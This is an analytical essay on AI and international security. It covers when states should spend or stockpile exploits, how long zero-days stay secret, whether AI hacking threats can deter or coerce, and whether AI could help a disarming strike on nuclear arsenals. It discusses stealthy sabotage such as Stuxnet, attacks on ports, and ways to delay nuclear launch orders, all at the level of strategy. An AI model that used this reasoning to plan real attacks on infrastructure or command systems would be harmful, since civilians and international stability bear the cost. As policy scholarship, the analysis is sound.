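AI that helps defenders find flaws lowers the chance that an unused exploit will still work later, so it should lead the owners of exploits to use them sooner. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev drew a similar conclusion about the market in zero-days. They wrote that when more people search for flaws, somebody else is more likely to find any given exploit, so it loses value and its owner has less reason to save it. A government with a large secret stock of exploits would lose some of them every month, and might use them in a dispute it would once have let pass.

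AI can also help defenders notice an attack, which lowers S and has the opposite effect. If every exploit in the second column stopped working after one use, S would be zero, the best threshold would rise from 2 to 3, and the exploit's value would fall to 3.70. The attacker would then have more reason to save it. How quickly states use their exploits therefore depends on whether AI helps more with finding flaws or with detecting intruders.

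High stakes also matter because, as Axelrod and Iliev point out, the biggest events in international politics are far more important than typical ones. If the six possible stakes double each time (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), the patient attacker in the example should wait for a 32. If P falls to 0.6, it should strike at 8 or more, which still means ignoring half of the occasions that arise. A government that cares mostly about one possible war may keep a few exploits for it even if most of them will be useless by then.

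The paper applies the model to real cases, including Stuxnet. Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, any of which somebody else might have found. It was also stealthy. Its designers made the centrifuges' control panel hide the changes in speed, and it went undetected for 17 months. Under the model, the best choice is to use a weapon with low persistence and high stealth soon, as the attackers apparently did. Concealment also helped because engineers who don't suspect sabotage may blame their own equipment, and a state that advertises its hacking skill gives them a reason to suspect it.

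Axelrod and Iliev use China's halt to rare-earth exports during a 2010 dispute with Japan as their example of bad timing. China supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, and importers had been content to rely on it for years. Japan released a detained Chinese fishing captain within three days. But the halt was obvious to everyone, and Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this power for something more important than the captain's release. A state that cuts off foreign customers' access to AI takes a similar risk.

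In the model, only the attacker makes decisions. The target doesn't respond to the threat of an attack by searching harder, and it has no exploits of its own to use first. The paper acknowledges that studying deterrence would require a two-sided model. It also notes that attackers may misjudge what they gain, as with Stuxnet, which set a precedent for industrial sabotage and alerted operators everywhere to the danger.

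### How long zero-days stay secret

The best historical figures on how long zero-day exploits last come from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied more than 200 of them from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after their discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days. Once somebody had found a usable flaw, writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

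A yearly loss of 5.7% corresponds to a P of about 0.94. The average life of 6.9 years suggests a lower P, about 0.87, if exploits are lost at a steady rate. With either number, the best threshold in the die example is still 4, so a government in that period had good reason to stockpile exploits and wait.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap between discoverers. Independent parties had rediscovered 12.7% of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in its data, with rates from 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. Neither study measures exactly what a spy agency wants to know, which is how often rival agencies find the same flaws and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry about these undisclosed discoveries, while the RAND figures cover flaws that became public.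 The RAND collection was also small and perhaps unusual.

These figures come from a time when people did most of the searching, and there seems to be no comparable rate for 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that P has fallen. Anthropic shortened its deadline for publishing serious flaws partly because other models were increasingly finding the same flaws, and in its Firefox test Mythos Preview kept returning to the same two bugs. If models of similar ability tend to look in the same places, a flaw that one of them finds easily won't stay secret for seven years.

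The doubling of recorded flaws in 2026 doesn't by itself show that a hidden exploit is likely to be found, because that also depends on how many flaws exist. If a program contains 10,000 exploitable flaws and defenders find 1,000 of them at random each year, a hidden exploit has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If the program contains only 2,000, the chance is 50%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for most software. Axelrod and Iliev also describe the supply of undiscovered flaws as "ever renewable", because every new version of a program brings new mistakes.

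By the same reasoning, a state's best reason to hide a model is that flaws only its own model can find should last longer than flaws that other models can also find. Once the state releases the model, or an equally good one appears elsewhere, defenders can search with it, and P falls for the whole stock of exploits at once. A government that wants to save exploits for a war would therefore prefer to keep the model that found them to itself. This is an inference from the timing model, but Project Glasswing applied the same principle in reverse by giving defenders access to a model so that they could find and fix flaws first.

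### Spending some flaws to prove the rest

Supporters of AI deterrence can reasonably reply that if a strong model can keep finding flaws, no single flaw matters much, so a state can reveal that it has the model and use up a few exploits to prove it. In Green and Long's terms, the exploits are no longer unique. In Axelrod and Iliev's, the state can replace an exploit that it loses by using it. If replacement were immediate and free, S would in effect rise to P, and the loss from using an exploit, w(P − S)V, would fall to zero. The best policy would then be to use exploits whenever there was anything to gain.

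Mythos Preview's searches and exploits cost little, which suggests that a state could reveal some flaws to deter a rival and still find more. A government could show a rival ten unknown flaws in the software of the rival's own ministries and let it repair them, leaving it unsure how many others remained. Revealing more flaws would be more convincing, because a state that had only 12 would be unlikely to give up ten. But no published case shows a state using AI-found flaws this way to deter another, so the argument rests on inference.

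Glasswing is the closest thing to a test. It involved no threat, but it showed that a model's owner can disclose many of the flaws the model has found and leave people more impressed with the model.

A state gives up less by revealing software flaws than by revealing how it would carry out an attack. Revealing ten flaws in office software would prove that it can break into office computers. To prove that it can stop trains, it would have to reveal its access to the signalling network and some knowledge of how that railway works, both of which are expensive to replace. RAND estimates that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years, as their vulnerabilities expire, costs between $125 million and $375 million, though AI may have lowered that cost.

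A demonstration also helps the rival find flaws it hasn't been shown. Programmers repeat their mistakes, so once the rival has repaired one flaw, its own AI can search for similar ones elsewhere. The demonstrating state's supply of undisclosed flaws also lasts only while the rival's models are worse at finding them.

### What governments and companies have done so far

In June 2026 the United States made some of its AI testing secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30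 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the developers and the government choose together.

The order leaves the models with the companies but keeps the government's measurements of them secret. The government may share its assessments with developers, but rivals and the public will not see how it ranks the models or where it has set the threshold. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for publishing a model, so it gives officials no new power to keep the strongest AI secret. The cut-off of foreign users later that month showed that officials had other ways to restrict access, but the existence of those models was already public knowledge.

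Thirty days with a new model could still help an agency that breaks into foreign networks, such as the NSA, because it could in principle search for flaws before anyone else had the same tool. The order ties early access to protecting critical infrastructure and subjects it to rules on use and disclosure, which it doesn't set out. It also creates a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, to find vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that agencies don't have to publish the flaws they find, so the NSA and others will decide whether and when anyone repairs them. The order permits this, although the clearinghouse's stated purpose is to get patches out.

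DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the NSA was playing a key role in the voluntary testing, and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Trump's June memorandum also called for high-security computing centres. Together, these suggest that the government is preparing to know more about AI hacking than it discloses. An agency could want that knowledge for defence alone, since it can't warn a power company about a danger it hasn't measured.

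AI companies have their models for some time before customers do, because they must test them and prepare them for sale. The order's early-access scheme depends on this interval. During that time, the strongest model may be one that only its developer and perhaps a few officials have used. Mythos Preview was an extreme case, since Anthropic announced it but withheld it from general sale. A producer state can therefore gain a secret advantage without running its own secret project, as long as its companies cooperate.

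The interval is hard to extend, though. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and a company can't earn the money back from customers who don't know the model exists. A company that holds back its best model also risks losing business to a competitor that doesn't. A government could remove the pressure to release the model by paying for it, but would then have to forgo the economic benefits of selling it or sell a weaker version.

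Governments also publish much of what a policy of secrecy would hide. Britain's AISI reports how far American models get in its tests, including Zero Energy. Moscow and Beijing can learn from these reports roughly how capable the models are. The reports don't reveal flaws in any real network, so Britain can warn its own companies without much hindering anyone's hackers. Chinese laboratories go further and release the parameters of models that compete with last spring's best American ones. China may have better models that it doesn't publish, but it is not hiding everything that could be useful for hacking.

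This evidence supports a narrower version of premise 4. States hid the security flaws they knew about and the networks they had entered long before AI, and they still do. The United States now also hides some of its measurements of what AI models can do. There is much less evidence of a state hiding the strongest models themselves, although a state that did this well would leave little evidence.

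Secrets of this kind also leak, as John Walker and the Shadow Brokers showed. A leaked exploit is useful only until people install the patch, but a thief who copied a secret model's parameters could keep using the model to find new flaws, and its owner might not know that anyone else had it.

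## Whether the threat of AI cyberattack can deter

Premise 3 is that a state can deter or coerce others by threatening them with AI hacking, as it could with nuclear weapons. This could mean that the state can stop others from hacking it, prevent a war by threatening to answer with a cyberattack, or force a rival to give something up. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

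Suppose state B is considering blockading an island that state A wants to protect. A announces that its AI will shut down B's ports if the blockade begins. The threat is meant to deter an act of force, so it has failed once B's ships surround the island. If A then shuts down the ports and offers to reopen them when the ships leave, it has moved from deterrence to compellence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) notes that compellence, unlike deterrence, can include a limited use of force.

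### Why nuclear threats deter

Nuclear weapons deter because they meet five conditions unusually well:

- The enemy knows that the weapon exists and what it does.
- The damage would be certain, and greater than any government could accept.
- Each side can tell who attacked it.
- The weapon survives a first strike.
- The enemy believes the threat.

Of these, the belief that the threat would be carried out is the weakest. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and the answer is still uncertain. A nuclear threat can still deter because the damage would be so great that even a small chance of it is frightening.

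Lonergan takes a further requirement, reassurance, from the strategist Thomas Schelling. The enemy must believe that it will not be punished if it complies, because otherwise it has no reason to comply.

Some simple algebra connects these conditions. Let G be what B expects to gain from the blockade and C the cost of losing its ports. Let p be the probability, in B's view, that its ports will close if it blockades the island, and r the probability that they will close even if it doesn't. By holding back, B avoids an expected loss of (p − r)C, so the threat deters B only if

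(p − r)C > G.

Suppose the blockade is worth $10 billion to B and closed ports would cost it $20 billion. If p is 0.6 and r is zero, B can avoid an expected loss of $12 billion by holding back, so it does. If B suspects that A may attack anyway, and r rises to 0.2, the avoidable loss falls to $8 billion and B goes ahead. B also goes ahead if r stays at zero but it has learned to run its ports by hand, which halves C and reduces the avoidable loss to $6 billion. Governments don't put a dollar value on an island this way, but the example shows how easily a moderate threat can fail to deter. The threat of a nuclear strike that would cost B $10 trillion would deter it even if the chance of a strike were one in a hundred, because the expected loss would be $100 billion.

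### Closing B's ports

A can tell B that it has a powerful model, and B can read public test results for similar ones. But A can't safely reveal how it would get into a particular terminal, for the same reasons that states generally hide exploits, so B has only a general idea of the weapon.

Ports are a fairly good target for hackers. A terminal has to know where each container is and which ship or lorry should take it, so losing the office computers can stop the cranes even if the crane controls are untouched. In July 2023 ransomware stopped container handling at Nagoya, Japan's busiest port, for about two and a half days. That November the port operator DP World found intruders in its Australian network and disconnected it from the internet. For three days its terminals there, which handle about 40% of the country's container trade, could not move containers in or out by road. An AI system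 could plausibly disrupt many ports this way at once, especially where terminals run the same software.

The damage may not be enough to deter B, because ports recover. The shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's main victims in 2017, rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and its chairman said that staff had kept about 80% of the usual volume moving by hand. A government prepared to blockade an island is already risking sanctions and war. Shipowners and insurers would also start avoiding its coast once fighting looked likely, so A would be threatening to stop traffic that the blockade had already reduced. Closing every port for six months might well be unacceptable to B, but no cyberattack has ever come close to doing that.

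The victim of a cyberattack usually has to work out who was responsible. Here A wants B to know, so it can claim the attack. However, other hackers can attack B too. If a criminal gang shuts down one of B's terminals during the crisis, B may conclude that A has attacked despite B's restraint, and A can't easily prove that it didn't. This raises r in the formula.

A's weapon would survive a first strike in the sense that A can keep copies of the model in several places. Its parameters fit on a few drives, although A also needs computers to run them. But B can cut off A's access to the ports by disconnecting terminals, changing passwords and replacing suspicious equipment. B chooses the date of the blockade, so it can do this the week before. Disconnected ports work more slowly, so A's threat would still do B some harm, but a country has no comparable way to put its cities out of reach of missiles.

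B has much more reason to doubt that a cyberattack by A would work than that A would order one. B can easily imagine A's leaders ordering an attack on some ports, because few people would die and A could stop at any time. A nuclear power's position is almost the reverse. Everyone accepts that a nuclear missile would destroy a city, but they may doubt that a president would give the order.

According to Lonergan, AI makes this condition easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. An attack at machine speed is hard to block, which makes a threat of punishment more convincing. But if A has delegated the attack to AI agents, B may wonder whether A could call them off, and so see less reason to comply. She adds that private companies build the most advanced AI, so governments will need those companies' cooperation to carry out their strategies. A company that also sells to shipping lines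 in B might not want its model used to close the ports they use.

### What the earlier literature found

Scholars debated cyber deterrence for years before any AI model could break into a network. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Nye (2017) blamed much of the confusion about it on comparisons with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence aims at what Nye calls "total prevention", because a single failure would be a catastrophe. Most hacking is more like crime, which governments try to reduce but don't expect to eliminate. By that standard, a country that suffers a hundred break-ins a year may still be deterring the attacks it most wants to prevent.

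Nye describes four ways to dissuade an attacker, and all of them are available to B when A threatens its ports. B can threaten to punish A with sanctions or missiles as well as cyberattacks. It can practise denial by keeping backups and training dockers to work without computers. Entanglement can dissuade A if an attack would also hurt A, for example because its own factories rely on parts shipped through B's ports. Finally, norms mean that some attacks would damage the attacker's reputation. In 2015 a group of governments at the United Nations, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Soesanto's list in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* is longer and includes delegitimisation and reputation.

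According to Nye, denial, entanglement and norms deter attacks even if B can't tell who is attacking it. They also make A's threat less useful. To carry out the threat, A would have to close ports its own traders use and break a norm it may have signed up to.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan reached a similarly cautious view of coercion in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, also from 2017. (Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan and wrote the 2025 essay on AI.) They asked whether a hacker could meet the standard requirements for a successful threat, such as clear communication, credibility and reassurance. They concluded that cyber power coerces poorly on its own but can help when combined with other kinds of pressure. They saw more promise in wearing down an opponent's forces, blocking its aims or isolating its leaders than in punishing its civilians. On that reasoning, A should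 threaten to disrupt the blockading fleet's fuel deliveries and communications rather than B's ports.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett went further in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Nuclear deterrence succeeds when no attack occurs, but rivals on connected networks are in constant contact, and each can gain a little every day through thefts and intrusions too small to justify a war. These gains add up, and a threat to punish some future attack does not prevent them. They wanted states to stay active in their rivals' networks instead, disrupting operations before they reach their own networks and forcing the other side's hackers to spend their time on repairs. They expected the two sides to learn from this contact which actions would go too far, a tacit understanding they called agreed competition. In later work they accept that ordinary deterrence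 still applies to cyberattacks as damaging as an armed attack.

This became the American doctrine of persistent engagement, which US Cyber Command adopted in 2018. In the island example, A's hackers would be inside the networks of B's military hackers long before the crisis, breaking their tools, and A would make no announcement about ports. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* treats the doctrine as complementary to deterrence because it raises an adversary's costs.

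In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) accept that disrupting adversaries may hurt them, but after eight years of the strategy they think it unlikely to lead to long-term stability. Disruption is particularly dangerous in a crisis, because a state that finds foreign hackers in its military network can't easily tell whether they came to break hacking tools or to prepare a wartime attack. Lonergan mentions research suggesting that Russia sees deterrence as continuing through peace and war, and doesn't distinguish as sharply as the United States does between threatening force and using it. A government that thinks this way may treat such an intrusion as the start of an attack.

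The best-known numbers on cyber coercion come from the 2018 book *Cyber Strategy*, for which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They judged that 11 of the operations, about 6%, had produced a concession, usually when the attacking state also applied other pressure, such as diplomatic or economic threats.

Many of the 192 operations were espionage and sought no concession, so the 6% doesn't measure how often cyber threats succeed. The data also leave out threats that worked without being carried out, and operations that both sides kept quiet. But if hacking were a powerful means of coercion, rivals who hacked each other this often would probably have won more than 11 concessions in 15 years. All of the operations took place before AI could run an intrusion, so the figure reflects only what human hackers achieved.

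### Krishnan's case that AI changes this

Krishnan thinks Mythos Preview has overturned three conclusions of the older scholarship, though he accepts that all three were relevant before Mythos. The first is that attackers succeed because defenders manage their systems badly, not because attacking is inherently easier. The second is that technical capability rarely produces decisive political effects, and the third is that the difficulty of attributing attacks limits attackers as much as defenders.

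His own argument is mostly about speed. An attacker can work as fast as it can prompt an AI, while a defender has to wait for procurement, certification and regulatory approval before installing a fix. Defensive AI can shorten the time it takes to write the patch, but not the time it takes to get it approved. In the port example, preparation that once took human hackers years would take weeks or days. A could then build its threat after the crisis started and aim it at whatever B valued at the time.

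Scale strengthens the case. The attacks in the 2018 dataset mostly came from teams that could prepare only a few operations at a time. With thousands of agents, A could threaten every port in B along with the customs service, the railways and the banks, and keep looking for new ways in as B closed the old ones. Small teams' failures may not be a good guide to what such a campaign would do, which is probably the best reason to distrust the 6%.

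Non-state actors are also hard to deter. Weapons of this quality used to take years or decades to spread from one government to others and then to criminals, and Krishnan thinks AI compresses this into a single release cycle. Deterrence by punishment needs an enemy that has something to lose and can be located, and a teenager with a downloaded model may meet neither condition. Persistent engagement works little better against thousands of amateurs with no headquarters to break into.

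Krishnan argues persuasively that AI makes hacking harder to deter, but he gives much less support for the idea that AI makes hacking a good way to deter anything else. His arguments about speed are relevant to the claim that attackers depend on bad management, but even there he blames defenders' slow procedures, which are a kind of management. He does not explain why a government that has lost the use of its ports for a week would abandon a policy it was ready to fight for. None of the AI-run intrusions described so far forced a government to change its policy.

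The spread of the capability also weakens A's threat. If nearly anyone can close a port, B has to defend its ports whatever it does about the island, and its precautions against criminals will also protect it from A. Complying also makes B less safe than it otherwise would, because A can promise only that its own hackers will stay away. A's threat would be stronger if A had a monopoly on the capability, but Krishnan's main argument is that no one will.

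He also overstates how far persistent engagement depends on state opponents. In October 2020 Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. The criminals recovered within weeks, which supports his pessimism about the doctrine's results but not his claim about its dependence on state opponents.

### AI is not one weapon

Lonergan's essay predates Krishnan's article by five months but contains an answer to it. She writes that AI is "not a military capability in itself". Like the political scientist Michael Horowitz, she calls it a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a nuclear weapon. It can help a navy with intelligence, logistics, drones and hacking, and each of these raises its own problems for deterrence. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*,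 similarly argue that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

A therefore doesn't make a specific threat by announcing "we have the best AI". B needs to know what would happen to it, which depends on A's hackers, their access and the state of B's ports. B also uses AI to guard those ports, perhaps with a model six months behind A's. The comparison with electricity does not completely defeat premise 3, because many weapons that run on electricity deter even though electricity itself does not, and an AI-run campaign against ports could still deter in the same way.

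A stronger objection is that the damage is reversible. Ports reopen after cyberattacks, as B's leaders already know from Nagoya and Maersk. Bahrami and colleagues think AI could repeat an attack so quickly that temporary damage became effectively permanent, but nobody has kept a defended port closed that way. Reversibility does give the attacker one advantage over a nuclear power that has destroyed a port, because the attacker can offer to undo the damage, as ransomware gangs do. If A encrypted B's cargo records and held the only key, it could promise to hand over the key when the blockade ended.

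Defenders can also adapt by patching their software, whereas neither side in the Cold War had a comparable way to protect its cities from missiles. B can rehearse fallbacks, as Estonia plans to, and send urgent cargo to ports that A hasn't hacked. Krishnan himself recommends manual fallbacks for systems that nobody can patch. He doubts that American institutions will act in time, and about 85% of US critical infrastructure is privately owned. But a government planning a blockade knows when to expect an attack and may have more power over its port companies than the US government has.

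*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal way to compare such preparations with threats. It models an attacker that may launch a cyberattack on a defender's infrastructure, and uses 1,000 variants of the model to compare five countermeasures, from strengthening resilience to threatening punishment. Each countermeasure has a probability of dissuading the attacker, some ability to limit the damage if the attack happens anyway, and a cost, which includes political capital and the risk of escalation. A backup system can therefore be worth buying even if it dissuades nobody, because it limits the damage. A pure threat of punishment is useful only if the attacker believes it. If the attack happens anyway, the defender must either carry out the threat at further cost or be seen to back down.

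In *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (Moratto, 2026), Garrison Moratto objects to the nuclear comparison because it suggests that a stable balance is available. He argues that states with powerful AI will reach stability only through control "of the continuum", not by negotiating a static balance of power, as they did under the old nuclear doctrines. Real Clear Wire syndicated the essay in September 2026, and another site published it as *Infinite Friction*.

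The first half of this claim is easy to defend. Cold War negotiators could count missiles, and a missile changed little from one year to the next. But an agreement that balanced two countries' AI models in March 2026 would have been out of date by the autumn. The second half puts Moratto closer to persistent engagement than to deterrence, because this kind of control would seem to require constant effort. The doubt that Healey and Snyder raise about persistent engagement then applies here too. If both sides seek control, it's not clear why the result should be a plateau.

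### What security leaders told OpenAI

Practitioners are less certain than either Krishnan or his critics. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's interviews with 18 people, most of them current or former senior officials and heads of research laboratories. None expressed confidence in predicting how AI would affect relations between states. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. He also thought that AI could by itself become "a central driver of strategic stability", a view closer to the nuclear comparison than most of the scholars would accept.

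This uncertainty is a problem for states making threats, because the effect of A's threat depends on what B's officials believe about A's AI. If they think such models are mostly hype, they will ignore a real capability. If they believe exaggerated claims about superintelligence, they may panic and attack first. Nuclear tests settled similar doubts by providing physical evidence that a weapon worked.

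Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, thought AI's effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a force that can't absorb it to a person who can't eat because their jaw is wired shut. A navy whose planners don't trust or understand an AI system won't rely on it in a confrontation over an island, however well it does in tests.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it sells AI to governments. Its employees wrote the paper and selected the quotations, and one of the 18 interviewees was its chief economist. The paper concludes that the AI laboratories have valuable information to contribute, which is true but also serves OpenAI's interests. The interviewees all came from American institutions, so they can't tell us how officials in Beijing or Moscow would respond to a threat. Pruet and colleagues published in February, two months before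 Mythos Preview, and wrote little about cyber deterrence specifically. However, the paper's central theme is uncertainty, which a company would be unlikely to choose if it wanted only to advertise its product's military importance.

### Preventing cyberattacks, preventing wars and winning concessions

The evidence that deterrence works is strongest for the most destructive cyberattacks. States spy on each other's networks constantly, and no threat has stopped them. But the major powers have not used cyberattacks to black out one another's cities, even where they seem to have had the access to do so. Volt Typhoon's hackers, for example, are not known to have sabotaged any of the American networks they entered, though they may be waiting for a war. Even so, the pattern fits Nye's suggestion that it may be easier to deter a major state from acts of force than to deter non-state groups from lesser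 acts. Lonergan likewise thinks great powers have done better at deterring specific cyberattacks than at discouraging hacking in general.

The fear of being hacked back is probably not what deters these attacks. American policy leaves open a response with any weapon, and a state considering an attack on the US power grid also has to consider sanctions and bombing. Retaliation by cyberattack alone has a less encouraging record. In May 2020 a cyberattack disrupted Iran's Shahid Rajaee port for several days. The Washington Post reported that Israel appeared to be responsible and was retaliating for an attempted attack on its water system. Israel later reported more attacks on its water facilities, and the two countries went on hacking each other for years.

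No government is known to have called off a war because of a threatened cyberattack, though successful deterrence is hard to see, so it may have happened. But larger threats have failed. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies repeatedly warned it of severe economic punishment. Russia invaded anyway, and the allies then froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, far more than a few weeks of closed ports would cost most countries. If A wants to protect its island, AI hacking looks more useful for helping to defeat the blockade than for punishing the country that starts it. It looks more useful still if A also has ships and missiles.

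Compelling a state to give something up is harder still, because its leaders have to back down in public. The most famous success of this kind was against a company. In 2014 hackers whom the United States linked to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures and demanded that it withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader. Sony cancelled the release after the hackers threatened physical attacks, rather than more hacking, against cinemas and the main chains refused to show the film. A week later Sony released it online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

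The closest real case to the port example is Costa Rica, where the ransomware gang Conti broke into the finance ministry and other agencies in April 2022. The customs system was down for weeks, and containers piled up while importers and exporters used paper forms. The gang raised its demand from $10 million to $20 million and urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government if it wouldn't pay. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency and refused. Costa Rica has no army, and the sum was small for a state. In the port example, B would have a navy at sea and A would be asking it to bring the ships home.

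## What AI cyber operations could do to nuclear arsenals

Even if hacking cannot deter other states as nuclear weapons do, it might weaken the nuclear arsenals they rely on. A state that lost its second-strike capability to hackers would have little protection from a nuclear attack or the threat of one. The hackers' government would then have enormous leverage, although the threat would come from its own nuclear missiles rather than from the hacking.

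### What a disarming strike requires

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to do. Five are military, and the other is to overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. The table lists the five military tasks and adds another, blocking orders to any forces that survive.

| Task | Why it is hard | What hacking could contribute |
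|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The victim may fire before the first warhead lands | False or missing warnings, delayed orders |
| Destroy missile silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | Very little |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They move between hiding places | Stolen schedules or position reports |
| Find and destroy submarines | The oceans are huge and water blocks radar | Stolen patrol plans |
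| Block orders to surviving forces | Orders can travel by several routes | Disabled links, for a time |
| Shoot down missiles that get away | They are fast and can carry decoys | Very little |

The attacker has to do all this almost at once, because any weapon it misses can fire back.

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. As Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the sensors first have to detect the attack and send the evidence to the country's leaders, who work out who is attacking and choose a response. Their order and the launch codes then have to reach the crews, and the missiles must launch and fly clear of the incoming warheads. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may leave enough time for these steps. A missile from a submarine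 near the coast can arrive in ten minutes or less, which probably doesn't. A hacker who delayed the warning by a few more minutes would make a successful launch even less likely.

Delaying a launch helps the attacker less if the victim did not plan to fire that early. American officials have historically preferred to wait for a confirmed nuclear explosion before launching missiles that cannot be recalled. A country that plans to wait relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, and submarines are the most likely to survive one.

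### Pimpale's case for an AI lead

Pimpale thinks nuclear states have been safe from a disarming strike because it would cost too much, not because physics rules it out. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country that tries to defend itself against a growing number of missiles will run out of money long before its rival. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million each, building interceptors would make sense.

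Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and that it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead.

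The tenfold figure is hard to derive from the company accounts Pimpale cites. At two American rocket companies, research and development makes up 28 to 48% of spending and administration another 21 or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the other 31 to 51% would remain, so the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and factory work. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 though its hardware may be worth only a few thousand.

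Hacking plays a small part in this plan. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but could exploit flaws like those Mythos found to confuse or delay its operators, or make them doubt what they see. Most of his argument is about engineering and could be right even if AI never improved hacking.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are much more doubtful. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, they argued that nuclear deterrence is likely to survive AI unless AI advances extremely fast.

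### Isolated networks and spare links

Nuclear command depends on old software that almost certainly has exploitable flaws, but many of its networks have no connection to the internet. Pimpale points out that isolation is not complete protection, because Stuxnet reached isolated computers. Still, an attacker can't keep probing an isolated network without risking discovery.

Winter-Levy's best objection is that the attacker would have to rehearse on a replica, as it would before sabotaging a power grid. A trial run on the real nuclear network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, but a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most secret networks in the world.

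Redundant links are another obstacle. According to Lalwani, the American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio networks. Winter-Levy adds that states use different software and radio frequencies for different links, and that some links use no digital technology at all. An exploit that disabled one link would therefore often fail against others.

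Pimpale finds weaknesses in all of these links. The United States sends orders to its submarines by very low frequency radio, because higher frequencies don't travel far through seawater. Its ground transmitters are easy targets. Aircraft trailing a long antenna can take over from them, but with about a tenth of the power, so an enemy could jam them. The aircraft also have not flown around the clock since 1991. Buried cables to the silos are much harder to cut. He concludes that an attacker could probably delay retaliation by submarines but might be unable to cut off the silos. Most of these weaknesses are to bombing and jamming, though, so better hacking would do little to exploit them.

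Even completely cutting off a country's leaders from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that their commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to fire. Russia has the Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as a design for automatic retaliation, while Pimpale says it passed authority to officers in a bunker, who would then decide. With either design, Russia might still retaliate if hackers stopped the Kremlin from giving orders.

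Both sides of the argument therefore see hacking mainly as a way to gain time. The attacker has to use that time to destroy the surviving weapons, and those at sea are the hardest to find.

### Finding the submarines

Winter-Levy compares the search for submarines to finding every needle in a haystack at once, when the needles are designed to be hard to find. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and he thinks it might also help attackers hack the systems navies use to track and communicate with their own submarines. Such hacking has limits, because a missile submarine on patrol mostly listens and avoids transmitting, so its own headquarters may not know exactly where it is.

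Pimpale has more confidence in satellites. Under some conditions radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake, and in clear weather certain lasers can reach submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Winter-Levy replies that the other side will take countermeasures, such as jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies can protect them.

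The attacker has a better chance in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garrisons. Only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. Pimpale considers a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible version. But launching 100,000 interceptors would be hard to hide, and a rival that noticed the launches could send more submarines to sea long before the system was ready.

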